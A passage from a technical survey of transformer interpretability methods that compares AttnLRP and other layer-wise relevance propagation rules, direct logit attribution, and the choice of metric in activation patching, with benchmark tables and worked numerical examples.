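| Gap between deletion curves, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Gap between deletion curves, Wikipedia | LLaMA 2-7B | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Gap between deletion curves, ImageNet | ViT-B-16 | 6.06 | 6.19 |
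| Top token is in the answer | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Top token is in the answer | Flan-T5-XL | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Subject is in the top two tokens | BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| Subject is in the top two tokens | GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| Subject is in the top two tokens | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| Correlation with removing single tokens | BERT-base | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Share of the logit kept | vision transformers | 0.82 | 0.29 |

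AttnLRP did better in most of the tests of which tokens matter, and its lead was by far the largest on Mixtral. That model also uses softmaxes to route each token to specialized subnetworks, so explanations have to be traced back through more of them. On ImageNet the two methods were almost equal, and the rule for the linear layers mattered much more. Switching from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule raised the score with constant weights from 2.53 to 6.06. The ranking is reversed on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues can't explain why, since the models have mostly similar components.

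You et al. suggest two reasons why the softmax rule can go wrong. If all the scores are near zero, attention is spread evenly by default, and the rule may credit tokens that have provided no evidence. If the scores are large but similar, the slope at the current scores is a poor guide to what would happen if a token were removed. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers. But on longer film reviews the two methods scored almost the same (0.26 and 0.25), and on the short reviews AttnLRP did slightly better in a deletion test despite its much lower correlation. Removing single tokens is also an imperfect standard, because it misses redundant cues.

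Another problem with dividing a product's relevance equally between its factors is that the result depends on the order of multiplication. For example, in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. You et al. built two networks without softmaxes that computed the same function in different orders, and the AttnLRP heatmaps for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. In ordinary attention, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this reordering.

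*HiLRP* shows that a heatmap can be useful even when it conserves little of the logit. The softmax rule kept only 29% of the logit, yet on the vision transformer ViT-B it located objects better than constant weights did. Nishankar and colleagues still prefer constant weights because they want the heatmap to decompose the logit. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists another recent method, DAVE, that also uses constant weights.

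### Negative activations and new architectures

Deep Taylor decomposition also assumes that hidden values are never negative. Layer normalization subtracts the mean, so its output nearly always includes negative values. Many transformers replace the ReLU with the GELU, a smooth function that dips slightly below zero. The GELU can pass its relevance on unchanged because it has one input and one output, but linear layers are harder to handle. If a neuron has inputs of 2 and −1.9 and both weights are 1, the $z^+$ formula gives the inputs 20 and −19 times the neuron's relevance, so one share is negative and both are large.

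For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues use a version of the gamma rule that favors positive contributions when the neuron's value is positive and negative ones when it is negative. For the earlier logit of −2, with contributions of +1 and −3, $\gamma = 0.25$ gives relevances of about +0.73 and −2.73. Both have the same signs as their contributions, which was not possible with the $z^+$ rule.

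Much recent work tries to make LRP easier to apply to new architectures. Nishankar and colleagues sort the operations in vision transformers into four types (linear maps, products, normalizations and rearrangements) and give each type one rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to individual operations instead of whole layers for the same reason. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds rules for positional encodings, which mark each token's position in the text, because ignoring them also breaks conservation.

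Mistakes in such software are easy to miss. Nishankar and colleagues found that if a single normalization layer runs without its special rule, the relevances at each token can add up to exactly zero without causing an error message. The heatmap still has a brightest point, which may well be on the object. The team therefore added a check that stops the program if any normalization layer runs without its rule.

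### Direct logit attribution

The logit of an output token has a simpler decomposition. Each attention head and each feed-forward block in a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream. The logit of token $w$ is the dot product of the final total $x$ with a list of weights $U_w$ for that token. If $c_m$ is what component $m$ added, then

$$z_w = x \cdot U_w = \sum_m c_m \cdot U_w$$

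**Direct logit attribution** treats each term of this sum as one component's contribution. It needs no root point and allows negative contributions. Its only approximation is to hold the scale of the final normalization constant.

Suppose a model has to continue a sentence with "Mary" or "John", and its components contribute as follows:

| Component | "Mary" | "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
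| Head that raises every name | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Head that copies "Mary" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Head that suppresses "John" | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Head that works against "Mary" | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 |

If we look only at the logit of "Mary", the first head is the most important and the third does nothing. The **logit difference** reverses this, because anything that raises both names equally, including a common shift, cancels out. For this reason, Arras and colleagues explained the logit difference between the singular and plural verbs. Ali and colleagues explained the difference between the positive and negative outputs of a DistilBERT sentiment model to look for bias. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but "lee" and "barry" pushed reviews towards positive and "chan" pushed them towards negative.

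When a question has more than two plausible answers, one can compare the correct answer's score with the average score of the plausible answers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does this for questions with four options, to also count components that help by lowering the scores of the wrong answers.

Direct logit attribution misses components that affect the logits through later ones. ALTI-Logit, which Arras and colleagues tested, also traces the attention heads' contributions back to the input tokens, but not those of the feed-forward blocks. On GPT-2 small it found the subject most often (0.867), but on Llama 3.2 1B it only tied with constant-weight LRP (0.690).

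### Measuring the effect of a patch

Activation patching can also detect indirect effects. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt and save its activations, then run it on a corrupted prompt that has a different answer. They then run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one. If this restores the original answer, the component matters. The size of the effect depends on which output they measure.

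Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared several measures on GPT-2 small, using prompts like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Earlier research had found two attention heads that make the correct name less likely. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

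The logit difference detected both heads, but the probability missed head 10 in layer 11. Patching this head lowered the original name's probability by 0.022, less than the threshold of 0.027. The name's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no head could have lowered it by much more than the threshold. Going by these averages, patching the head removed nearly three quarters of the probability, which would lower the log-probability by about 1.3. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original name's probability started at 0.0005, and only the logit difference still detected the two heads.

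The measure also affected where a model seemed to store facts. Zhang and Nanda patched the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and compared the last token of the subject with its middle tokens. The total effect at the last token was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise instead of swapping in another subject, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77 respectively, so the measure changed which position seemed more important.

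Saturation may explain part of this. If the correct token starts with log-odds of −5, a patch that adds 2 raises its probability by 0.04, while a patch that adds 4 raises it by 0.26. Doubling the effect on the log-odds multiplies the effect on the probability by more than six, so a slightly stronger position can look dominant.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because it excludes heads that raise the logits of every name. They also accept the relative entropy between the model's output and that of the clean run. But a better measure can't fully correct the errors caused by a poor choice of corruption. When the input was corrupted with random noise, head 10 in layer 0 seemed to harm the answer, although it normally helps. The logit difference reduced this false effect but did not remove it. Their tests covered models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by current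 standards.

More recent work mostly follows this advice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, also says that a logit difference is often more informative than one token's probability. However, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses a difference in probability for subject-verb agreement. It describes the logit version as the sum of the logits of all singular verbs minus the sum for all plural verbs. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves this difference unchanged only if there are as many singular verbs as plural ones.

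A logit difference also doesn't show which of the two logits changed, and it leaves out all other tokens. A patch could raise "Mary" above "John" while making both very unlikely. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) therefore reports both the logit difference and each answer's log-probability for its patches in Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

Patching one component at a time misses some effects, whichever measure is used. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) derives which interactions between two components such patches can't detect, depending on whether the connection between them is linear, a normalization, a softmax or a gate. For example, suppose the output is the product of two components' activations, and both activations are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Patching either clean activation alone into the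 corrupted run leaves the output at 0, but patching both restores it to 1.
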